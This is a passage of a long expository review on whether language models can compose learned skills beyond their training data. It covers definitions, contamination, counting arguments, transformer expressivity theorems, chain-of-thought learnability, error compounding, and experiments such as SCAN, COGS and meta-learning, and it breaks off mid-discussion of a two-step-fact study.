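# Whether AI systems can compose learned skills beyond their training distribution

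## What it means to combine skills outside the training data

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) defines compositional generalisation as the capacity to combine learned skills in ways not seen in training. The idea comes from the study of language. People routinely produce sentences that nobody has uttered before, and *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt's remark that language "makes infinite use of finite means". Researchers now ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have the same ability. These models learn mostly from text that people wrote. If a model can only reproduce combinations of skills found in that text, human writing roughly marks the limit of what it can do, but a model that can chain simple skills into abilities that no text displayed can do more, and nobody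 can determine its limit from the data.

### How a language model is trained

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It acquires its skills in stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the model with all of its training data, which few developers do. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the model was first pretrained to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and scientific papers. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens, with more code, mathematics and question answering. A shorter stage on long documents followed, producing the base model.

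Further training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, still by predicting the next token. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the score often comes from a verifier, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a fixed, rule-based check that replaces a learned scoring model. When the score is only right or wrong, RL can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. This is one reason researchers report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

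Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This matters for combining skills because the model can then read the result of one step when it works on the next. A model that answers at once has to do both steps internally.

A modern model's training data comes from several stages. A combination of skills that is missing from the RL problems may well have occurred in pretraining. A good deal of confusion in this literature comes from studies that control the data in one stage and draw conclusions about all of them.

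### Skills and composition

Researchers have no agreed unit of skill, so an atomic skill is whatever a given study treats as a single unit. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a skill is the ability to work out what one particular function does to a string of letters. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), it is the use of a single arithmetic operator. In *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), it is a whole strategy, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers, which would be a long chain of skills by Park and colleagues' standard.

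Composition in the strict sense means using the output of one skill as the input of another, written f(g(x)). For example, a cook with a metric scale might need to adapt a recipe for four people to serve six. The cook scales 8 ounces of flour up to 12 (g), then converts 12 ounces to about 340 grams (f). A cook who had only practised scaling and converting separately would be composing the two skills. Researchers also use the word more loosely, for several skills that appear together in one answer in no fixed order, as in a sentence about sewing that has to contain both a metaphor and a valid syllogism.

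A model that can perform each step of a task may still fail to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures this "compositionality gap" as the proportion of examples for which a model gets both single steps right but the combined question wrong. For example, a model may correctly name a book's author and, when asked separately, give that author's birth year, yet give the wrong year when the question mentions only the book. Press and colleagues documented the gap in GPT-3 models in 2022, and the 2025 paper found it in newer models too.

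### Four kinds of novelty

A model's training distribution is the range of examples from which its training data came, along with how often each occurs. An example is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training examples in some specified way. The difference has to be specified because the term "out-of-distribution" has at least four different meanings.

Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues use, shows the differences well. The player gets a few numbers and must combine them with the four basic operators to reach a target, using each number once. For instance, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

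Suppose a model has been trained on division and addition, but no training puzzle had a solution of the form A/B + C. Solving such a puzzle requires combining known skills in a new way, an ability linguists call systematicity. *Compositionality decomposed* tests this ability with plausible pairs of words that appeared only separately in the model's training data.

Suppose instead that the training puzzles had three or four numbers and the test puzzles have five or six. Solving the longer puzzles is called length generalisation. It can be a different achievement, since a longer problem may only require repeating a familiar step more times. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) makes this point and offers some evidence that length is not the only difficulty. In one setting of its benchmark, only 10.8% of the test problems were longer than the training problems, yet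 every model solved fewer than 40% of the test problems.

How the steps depend on each other can also be new, even when the skills and the length stay the same. For example, (A/B − C)/D and A/(B − C/D) both use two divisions and one subtraction. In the first, each result feeds the next step in reading order. In the second, the model has to write "A divided by" before it has produced the divisor, so it must plan ahead.

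Finally, a task may need a skill that the model never learned, such as a Countdown puzzle that can only be solved by raising a number to a power. The closest example in the literature is what Sun and colleagues call transformative generalisation. Their training problems include polynomials that can be solved by trying rational roots, while the matching test problem is a fifth-degree equation that needs a clever substitution. The example is imperfect because Sun and colleagues control only the problems used in RL. The base model was trained on a large part of the web, and algebra textbooks discuss such substitutions, so it may have already learned the technique.

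"Composition" properly covers new combinations and new structures of dependence. Longer chains are a borderline case. Each link is a composition, and Yuan and colleagues count chains of more than two functions as compositional, but Park and colleagues insist on measuring length separately. It seems wiser to keep a separate name for length, because a model can pass one test and fail the other. The term excludes skills the model never learned, but what counts as a never-learned skill depends on which skills are treated as atomic. Yuan and colleagues describe a newly mastered combination of f and g as a "genuinely new" skill. A critic who reserves "skill" for f and g could accept all their measurements and still deny that the model had learned a new one.

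### Why absence from the data is hard to prove

All of this assumes that we can tell what the training data lacked. That is difficult for a model trained on the web, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges before turning to a toy setting. For example, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, seemed to handle photographs and drawings or paintings equally well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that when researchers retrained it on only one of these types, its performance across types fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, an older and much smaller collection. Much of CLIP's apparent generalisation had come from the breadth of its original training data.

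Some authors use the term "in-distribution" more loosely. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) applies it to prompts to which a model can reasonably respond, and acknowledges that this usage is colloquial. This definition may work well enough for designing software around a model, but it is circular when the question is what models can do beyond their training data, because any success would show that the prompt was in-distribution.

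Contamination usually means that the training data contains test problems or close copies of them. Close copies are harder to filter out because standard filters look mainly for shared strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", items so similar that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if the wording differs. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for about 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

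The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model judged the matches, and it wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. With a hundred candidates per problem, errors at that rate could produce a false match for many problems, which is presumably why a second, stronger model re-examined the flagged pairs. The effect on scores is more reliable because it comes from a controlled experiment. Spiesberger and colleagues mixed artificial duplicates of some problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into further training at the rate they estimated for real data (4 items in 10,000), and accuracy on *other* problems from that benchmark rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Leaks can also distort studies of RL. Ettinger and colleagues cite findings that spurious rewards worked as well as true ones when the midtraining data contained the test.

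### Four ways to argue for absence

The cleanest way to ensure that a test falls outside the training data is to build that data oneself. *At the Edge of Understanding* describes a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so a misspelt word at test time is almost certainly new to the model. Yuan and colleagues start from an existing model and teach it functions designed to avoid contamination. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) states that the source of the difference between training and test data determines how much control the experimenter has, and therefore what conclusions can be drawn. Full control usually requires a small model or an artificial task. Partial control is easier to achieve but gives weaker evidence. Park and colleagues, for example, removed a family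 of Countdown solutions from their RL data, then found that the base model could already write every one of them, though very rarely for a puzzle where it was correct.

A second approach is to test a model on problems written after its training data were collected. These problems cannot appear in the data word for word, but only their text is guaranteed to be new, so a new programming exercise can easily be an old one with different names.

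If the training data are public, researchers can search them. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear verbatim among trillions of training tokens. A match is good evidence that the model was exposed to the text, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it wasn't. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) gives two reasons: a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a sentence from an exact search, and the index the paper used for the OLMo 2 models leaves out their last stage of pretraining. A more basic limitation is that these tools search for strings, so they can't list the passages that combine particular skills, such as using a metaphor and a syllogism.

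The remaining approach is to count combinations. It doesn't require access to the training data, so it is useful for models whose makers keep that data secret. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known test based on this approach.

### The counting argument

Take a list of 1,000 skills and choose five of them. The number of possible sets is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

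A training corpus of 15 trillion tokens can be divided into 150 billion passages of 100 tokens, each about as long as a short paragraph. If every passage showed exactly five of the skills, and no two passages showed the same five, the corpus would cover 1.8% of the 8.25 trillion sets. A set drawn at random would have a more than 98% chance of never having appeared in the corpus.

Part of this is generous to the corpus. Real writing repeats popular combinations endlessly, and most short passages probably show fewer than five skills from any given list, so true coverage could be far lower. Other assumptions flatter the conclusion:

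- Each passage shows no more than five skills. A passage with eight contains 56 different sets of five, and 150 billion such passages would have room for all 8.25 trillion sets if none overlapped.
- The skills are really distinct. If the 1,000 boil down to 100, because simile and metaphor draw on much the same ability, only about 75 million sets remain, and the corpus has some 2,000 passages for each.
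- The sets are random. What people actually ask for clusters around useful combinations, which are the ones that writers are most likely to have covered.

Yu and colleagues had only 101 skills, too few to settle the question by counting possible combinations alone. They therefore also estimated how often each skill and each topic appears in a corpus, and multiplied these frequencies to estimate how often a combination would appear. This assumes that skills occur independently, which they could check only for pairs. Skills that tend to occur together will appear in the same passage more often than estimated.

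Even if the count is right, a correct answer for five skills that no passage ever combined does not prove that the model composed them. Each passage with five skills contains five sets of four, so the imagined corpus holds 750 billion sets of four, counting repeats, but only 41.4 billion different ones exist. If these were spread evenly, each different set would occur about 18 times. Four of the five skills could therefore have appeared together repeatedly in the training data, and the model may have only added the fifth.

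The answer might also use the skills separately, with a metaphor in one sentence and a red herring in the next, neither depending on the other. Sun and colleagues excluded such problems from their compositional test. Novelty alone is also weak evidence that a model has combined skills. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cites a finding that about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that no training sentence shared, and a garbled sentence can easily have a new structure too. Better evidence would be a model that has learned f and g separately and solves f(g(x)), while an otherwise identical model that never learned g fails. Only an experimenter who controls the training data can make that comparison.

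## What mathematics says about combining skills

The counting argument suggests that a corpus is too small to contain most combinations of skills, but it gives no reason to expect that a model will handle the missing ones. Arora and Goyal (2023) offered a reason in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. Most of the pessimistic theorems are instead about whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, could compute a composed function at all, even with ideal parameters. Whether training would find those parameters is a separate problem, and people often quote a theorem about one problem as if it settled the other.

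### Why competence might spread to unseen combinations

Arora and Goyal start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that describe how a model's prediction error on new text falls as the model and its training data grow. They use this one:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 represents the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The rest is excess loss, which roughly halves when N and D both grow tenfold.

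To connect excess loss with skills, Arora and Goyal assume that text comes in pieces and that understanding each piece takes k skills, drawn independently at random from a long list. They test understanding with multiple-choice questions. In one example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and the model must choose who feared it. A model that can't tell whom "they" refers to gives both answers equal probability, which adds to its excess loss. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on such questions closely track excess loss in general. They then define a model's competence on a skill as its success rate on the pieces that need that skill.

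The difficulty is that mistakes may cluster. A model that fails on 10% of pieces could, for all anyone knows, fail on every piece that involves irony. Random draws make this impossible for large groups of skills, because each piece that needs irony also needs k − 1 other skills, and a mistake there counts against those too. Let θ be the share of pieces with a mistake. Rearranged slightly, the theorem is that at least a share 1 − α of the skills go wrong in at most a share βθ of their pieces, provided that

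kθ · D(αβ‖α) > H(θ)

The term H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) reflects how many ways there are to choose the failed pieces. The term D(x‖α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)) reflects how unlikely it is that randomly drawn skills would fall so heavily on one group. When the second effect outweighs the first, no choice of failed pieces can concentrate failures that heavily on one group of skills. For example, with mistakes on 10% of pieces and eight skills per piece, at least 80% of skills fail in no more than about 31% of their pieces. With sixteen skills per piece, the figure drops to about 24%, so in this theory complex text teaches skills better than simple text.

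The argument extends to combinations of skills by joining the pieces at random in twos. If each piece needs k random skills, each double piece needs 2k, which is the same as k random *pairs* of skills. The model fails on a double piece if it fails on either half, so its failure rate at most doubles. If the model has also grown enough to halve its excess loss, the two changes cancel, and the guarantee for single skills now holds for pairs. A tenfold increase in scale therefore takes the model from single skills to pairs, a hundredfold increase to sets of four, and a thousandfold increase to sets of eight.

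In Arora and Goyal's example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is reasonably good at each. A successor trained on 10 trillion tokens should be about as good at combining most sets of eight skills, of which there are about 2.5 × 10^27. Even if those tokens formed 100 billion passages with twenty skills each, they could contain only about 1.3 × 10^16 of these sets, so almost all the possible sets would be new to the model.

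This elegant argument depends heavily on the scaling law. If skills really mix at random, new text contains many combinations that were absent from the training data, so a falling loss on new text already means that the model can handle them. The theory explains how that success must spread across skills, but not why a network generalises in the first place. Arora and Goyal say that they use scaling laws precisely to avoid analysing training. They also guarantee competence only on text from the same distribution as the training data, so the new combinations are unseen but not out-of-distribution in their sense.

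The proof also uses a weak notion of combination. The glued pieces are unrelated, so competence on a pair of skills can mean just answering two separate questions correctly. The proof does not require the output of one skill to feed into the other.

### Are skills drawn at random?

The theory allows some skills to be more common than others. It also allows separate clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, but the draws within each cluster must be independent. Suppose instead that the 10,000 skills come in 100 bundles of 100, such as the skills of chemistry or of cookery, and that every passage draws on a single bundle. Only about 1.9 × 10^13 sets of eight can then occur in text, and the corpus above has room for each of them nearly 700 times, so none of them would remain unseen. Sets that cross bundles would still be unseen, but the theory makes no prediction about them because no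 text requires them. Mistakes can also cluster again, because a model that succeeds on 90% of text might fail completely at ten bundles, or a tenth of all skills.

Real text presumably lies between these extremes, since people do write about subjects like the chemistry of cooking. But combinations that cross bundles would best show a model going beyond its data, and they are also the combinations for which random drawing is least plausible.

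Most later theories in this style still assume some form of independence. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) assumes that a model learns each skill independently with a fixed probability, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) links skills to each other independently at random. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) more realistically makes simpler skills prerequisites for advanced ones. It also assumes, less optimistically, that a model learns to compose skills only after reading enough texts in which pairs of them occur together. Yu and colleagues' Skill-Mix, the test built on counting combinations, grew out of Arora and Goyal's theory and is a better way to check that theory's predictions than further theorems are.

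### What a transformer can compute without writing anything down

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from other positions through several "attention heads", each of which takes a weighted average of that information. The average stays small however long the text is, and the best-known negative result is based on this limit. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) consider a prompt that lists everyone's mother (the function g) and profession (f), then asks for the profession of John's mother, f(g(John)).

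The proof replaces the layer with three people. Xavier knows the name in the question, Grace knows g and Faye knows f. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question depends on Helen, so her message has to cover everybody. With n people and n possible professions, there are n^n possible versions of f, and it takes n log n bits (with logarithms to base 2) to identify the true one. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two versions of f produce the same message, and those versions give at least one person different professions. If that person is Helen, Xavier can't know the answer.

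In a real layer, Faye's message is the contribution that her part of the prompt makes to each average. For each of H heads this consists of d + 1 numbers of p bits. So the layer can't be right for every prompt if

H(d + 1)p < n log n

and its chance of error, over random functions and questions, is at least R/(3n log n), where R is the shortfall in bits. A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision can pass on about 198,000 bits, so the theorem takes effect at roughly 14,350 people. Even then the guaranteed error rate starts near zero, and it can never exceed one third.

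Peng and colleagues note that g hardly matters in the proof. The difficulty is looking up an entry in f when the position that must produce the answer doesn't yet have the information that identifies the entry. More important here, both functions are in the prompt. If the model had learned f in training, f would be in its parameters, and the proof places no limit on the processing that follows the averages. The theorem concerns the flow of information within a prompt, so it doesn't show that a model can't chain two skills it has learned.

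Real models also have dozens of layers, and a second layer can look up Helen once the first has identified her. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on multi-layer models that doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture. Their task chains L functions, each of which takes the previous result plus a new piece of the question. A model with L + 1 layers can do this with very few parameters, while a model with L layers fails whenever Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the prompt length. The proof relies on the fact that each position in these models receives information only from earlier positions, so the positions that hold the functions have no information about the question, which comes at the end.

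That exponent is so small that, for two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the threshold is only about 1.06, which any real model exceeds many times over. The theorem establishes that width can't always replace depth as prompts grow without limit, but it doesn't predict failure in any model that people use. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the method to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute, and finds that even a very large number of linear layers can't make up for a missing ordinary layer.

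*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that the task in Chen and colleagues' proof is also harder than following a plain chain such as "the mother of the mother of John". For plain chains, the known limits rest on conjectures in complexity theory. If these hold, no fixed number of layers can handle chains of every length, but the required depth may grow very slowly as chains get longer. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) describes a construction in which each layer doubles the number of links covered, so eight layers can follow 128 links.

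### What written-out steps change

If the model can write "John's mother is Helen" before it answers, later positions can look up Helen directly, which removes the difficulty in Peng and colleagues' proof. Chen and colleagues show that a single layer can solve their task with one written step per function.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps in general. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class known as TC0. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input, using gates that count how many of their inputs are on. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a recent survey, confirms that essentially all known results tend to put transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. Merrill and Sabharwal show that written steps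 enlarge the class by an amount that depends on how many the model may take:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | Probably cannot track the state of every simple machine |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory (the class L) | None known where these few steps help |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and perhaps more | Tracking the state of such a machine through n moves |
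| About n² | Some problems believed to be out of reach without steps | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) | Solving systems of linear equalities |

The proof of the positive results constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each written token records one move of the machine, and attention lets the model reconstruct what is currently on the tape. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified network and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. The limits in the table also depend on standard conjectures, such as the claim that TC0 doesn't contain all the problems in the larger classes.

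These results remove one general argument for pessimism, because they show that a transformer can compose simple operations into any efficient algorithm if it writes out enough steps. But Merrill and Sabharwal choose the parameters by hand, so their proof doesn't show whether training on human text would produce them.

### What training can find

Parity is the standard example of a function that a network can represent but struggles to learn. In one version, 16 of 32 bits are secretly chosen, and the answer is whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. Anyone who knows which bits count can work this out easily, but a learner sees only strings and answers, and there are about 601 million possible secret sets. The learner also can't improve its guess gradually, because a rule that uses 15 of the 16 correct bits predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. Gradient descent, the usual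 training method, fails here because it works by repeatedly adjusting the parameters in whichever direction slightly reduces the error, and almost no direction does.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), Wies, Levine and Shashua added the intermediate results to the training examples. These are the parities of pairs of secret bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. With 32 bits there are 15 steps, each depending on only two earlier values. They proved that a simple recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) then learns the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the number of bits. Without the steps, it needs exponentially many. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT, a language model from 2018, on the task. It learned the 32-bit version easily with the steps, but had learned nothing without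 them after more than two million updates.

Their result applies not only to parity but to any function in P, which the network can learn efficiently given enough intermediate steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the positive result for parity to a one-layer transformer, which can learn parity in a single update if training supplies the correct steps. If the model has to generate its own steps, it can still learn parity quickly, provided it uses extra data to check them.

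Kim and Suzuki note that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the secret bits in a parity problem from a modest number of examples. Learning from an averaged error signal, however, fails. Wies and colleagues note that their exponential gap applies to gradient descent on the full dataset, and that a variant using small random samples can learn parity from a specially designed starting point.

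In the parity result, the training examples contained every step of the chain, and the network learned to reproduce those steps on new inputs. This shows how much a written demonstration of the chain helps, but it isn't evidence that models compose skills beyond their training data. A model that combines skills in ways nobody has demonstrated needs some other way to arrive at the steps.

Training on shorter chains first can reduce the number of examples needed to learn long ones. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* studies chains of k lookups. For a broad class of learners, including many gradient-based methods, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k if the data show only final answers. If training moves from one lookup to two, then four, then eight, a modest number is enough, because each stage joins two copies of what the model has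 just learned. This requires data with examples at each stage.

RL is another route, since the model produces its own steps and needs only a score, but the theoretical results are mixed. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies a chain of parities that a model has failed to learn by imitation. RL also fails, because the model almost never produces a fully correct chain. If each of twenty links were a coin toss, about one attempt in a million would earn a reward. Revealing part of the solution makes the rest learnable. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies data that mix short and long demonstrations of parity, and finds that pretraining alone fails but RL afterwards succeeds. However, those data already contained complete demonstrations for RL to reinforce.

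*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a condition for learnability that helps explain both findings. Roughly, a correct intermediate step must make a correct final answer more likely, given how the base model behaves at the other steps. In parity with a secret set, one more correct choice doesn't improve the odds of a correct answer until all the others are right. Many practical problems are probably easier in this respect. In algebra, for example, a correct first step usually improves the odds.

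At least one proof also shows that a model can learn to solve problems longer than those in its training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) analyses a task in which the model tracks a changing state by writing out each step. Gradient descent on short problems teaches a one-layer transformer to solve problems longer by a constant factor, and repeated training on its own solutions extends the range further. This is a counterexample to the claim that models learn only what their training examples show, but it covers only length generalisation on an artificial task and doesn't show that a model can combine different skills.

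### How errors compound

Even a model that has learned every step may fail on a long chain. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the answer is right only if every step is, then a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = p^n

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, a 100-step chain succeeds 37% of the time. The success rate falls to one half at n = ln 2/(−ln p), which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible chain about ten times longer, which is one reason small gains in accuracy might produce large gains in the length of task that a model completes.

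*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the use of this formula against language models to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and to Dziri and colleagues, both in 2023. The formula also provides a baseline. If a model gets 90% on f and 90% on g, independence predicts 81% on the combination, and a lower score suggests that the skills interfere with each other. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses the product of single-skill accuracies as this baseline.

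The prediction depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right in chains of 100 steps. It completes 99% of the chains correctly if all its errors fall in the same 1% of chains, but none if every chain contains exactly one error. Wies and colleagues rely on a weaker bound that holds however the errors are related: the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the steps' error rates. At a 1% error rate per step, this guarantees at least 90% success over ten steps but guarantees nothing over a hundred.

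*Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors concentrate at a few "key tokens", while context makes most other tokens almost certain. If only 10 tokens in 100 carry a 1% risk of error, the success rate is 90%, compared with 37% if all 100 carry that risk.

Error correction is a bigger problem for the formula. The formula assumes that a wrong step has no effect on what the model does next, but a model that notices a mistake goes back and repairs it. The final answer can then be right even if some steps were wrong at first. Suppose that at each step, a chain on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a chain that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. The share of chains on track settles at r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 91%, whether the chain has a hundred steps or ten thousand. If r is zero, this reduces to the original formula.

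How large r can be depends on the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that a single wrong token makes the output fail if it must match a target exactly, but under looser standards an error matters only once the intended meaning can't be recovered. A proof with a false lemma can be repaired, while an agent that deletes the only copy of a file may be unable to restore it.

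Mistakes left in the text can also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model of this effect in which the failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t − 1). With a first-step failure rate (q) of 1% and growth (c) of 5% per step, the rate reaches about 11% by step 50. The effect begins only after the first mistake, so it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, but it makes recovery harder. The equation is a qualitative sketch with no values fitted to data, so experiments are needed to find how quickly the failure rate grows in real models.

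## Experiments on models trained from scratch

Researchers who write all of a model's training data know exactly which combinations it lacks. They can therefore test an argument made in 1988 by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, that neural networks were poor models of human thought. People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", because both sentences use the same parts and the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded neural networks as devices that learn associations, and such a device could learn one sentence without learning the other. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) described the evidence from thirty years of attempts to prove them wrong as "inconclusive". Some networks failed on new pairs of familiar items, while others behaved systematically.

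### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the challenge into SCAN, a test for modern networks. The model reads a command in simplified English and must output the actions that carry it out. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes four right turns, each followed by a jump. The 13 words of the language allow 20,910 commands.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation. They tried 180 versions on each way of splitting the commands into training and test sets. The best version for each split scored as follows:

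| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The random split also required new combinations, and one network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands, or roughly 840. But even with half as many training commands, every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after" had already appeared in training, so a network could do well just by joining familiar phrases.

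The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative. Both commands appeared only by themselves in training, but the networks had also seen the action of turning left in many sequences, because it was part of the answer to commands like "walk left". They had seen the jumping action only in the answer to "jump". Inside the network that Lake and Baroni examined, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while the representation of "jump" wasn't close to any other.

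It's debatable whether this is a failure to compose. Nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", and Lake and Baroni grant that the task may be too opaque for a machine without this evidence. So they added combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn to combine the word, but only gradually, whereas someone who had grasped the rule for "twice" would immediately apply it to any new verb. *Jump to better conclusions*, a direct reply, argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation.

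Networks with high scores could also make odd mistakes. One that did well on "turn left" correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", which suggests that it had not learned the rule.

On the length split, part of the difficulty was ending the output at the right length. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even then, accuracy fell from about 96% on commands that required 24 actions to 23% on those that required 48.

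Later studies changed both the test and the networks. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used new splits in which networks had to recombine words they knew well, such as "jump", "around" and "right". According to *Compositionality decomposed*, these splits gave considerably more evidence of systematic behaviour, but the researchers still concluded that the networks didn't learn compositionally. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a network that processed word order and word meaning separately did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks.

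Two tests from 2020 extended the problem to richer language and to transformers. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen trained models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, then tested them on sentences that put familiar words into new roles, such as using a noun as an object when it had appeared only as a subject in training. Accuracy was 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but 16–35% on these. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers and colleagues introduced CFQ, a set of questions that models translate into database queries. They split the questions so that individual parts were about equally common in the training and test sets but the combinations were as different as possible. Models that scored above 95% on a random split averaged under 20% on this one.

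### Training a network to compose

In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might discover general rules if it practised in many settings with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). In ordinary SCAN training, "walk" always means the same thing, so the network can memorise how to use it. In the new method, meta-learning for compositionality, every training episode has its own invented grammar. The network receives a few examples in which made-up words stand for coloured circles or for operations such as "repeat three times", and must then carry out a new instruction. Since the meanings change with every episode, the network can't rely on memorised ones and has to work them out from the examples and combine them.

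A small, standard transformer trained on many such grammars answered roughly 80% of questions about new ones correctly, about the same as adults. It also made similar mistakes, partly because Lake and Baroni had included typical human errors in the training answers. With the same kind of training, a network nearly solved the "jump" split of SCAN but failed on the length split.

Woydt and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, reject the claim that networks trained by meta-learning compose as humans do. They argue that these networks manage compositional tasks, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning. The objection has some force, because the test grammars were new but came from the same generator as the training grammars, whereas people can use a new verb without first practicing on thousands of languages of the same type.

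The 2023 paper refutes the claim that an ordinary network can't learn systematic behaviour, at least within a family of tasks it was trained on. The result is compatible with Fodor and Pylyshyn's weaker claim that a network's design doesn't guarantee such behaviour.

### Two-step facts

In SCAN, the command contains everything the network needs. Language models often have to combine facts they learned in training instead. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied this with an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts, comparable to "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". Together, two such facts can imply a two-step fact, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The model, an eight-layer transformer, has to complete two-step facts without first writing down the intermediate entity, which is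 "Michelle" in this example.

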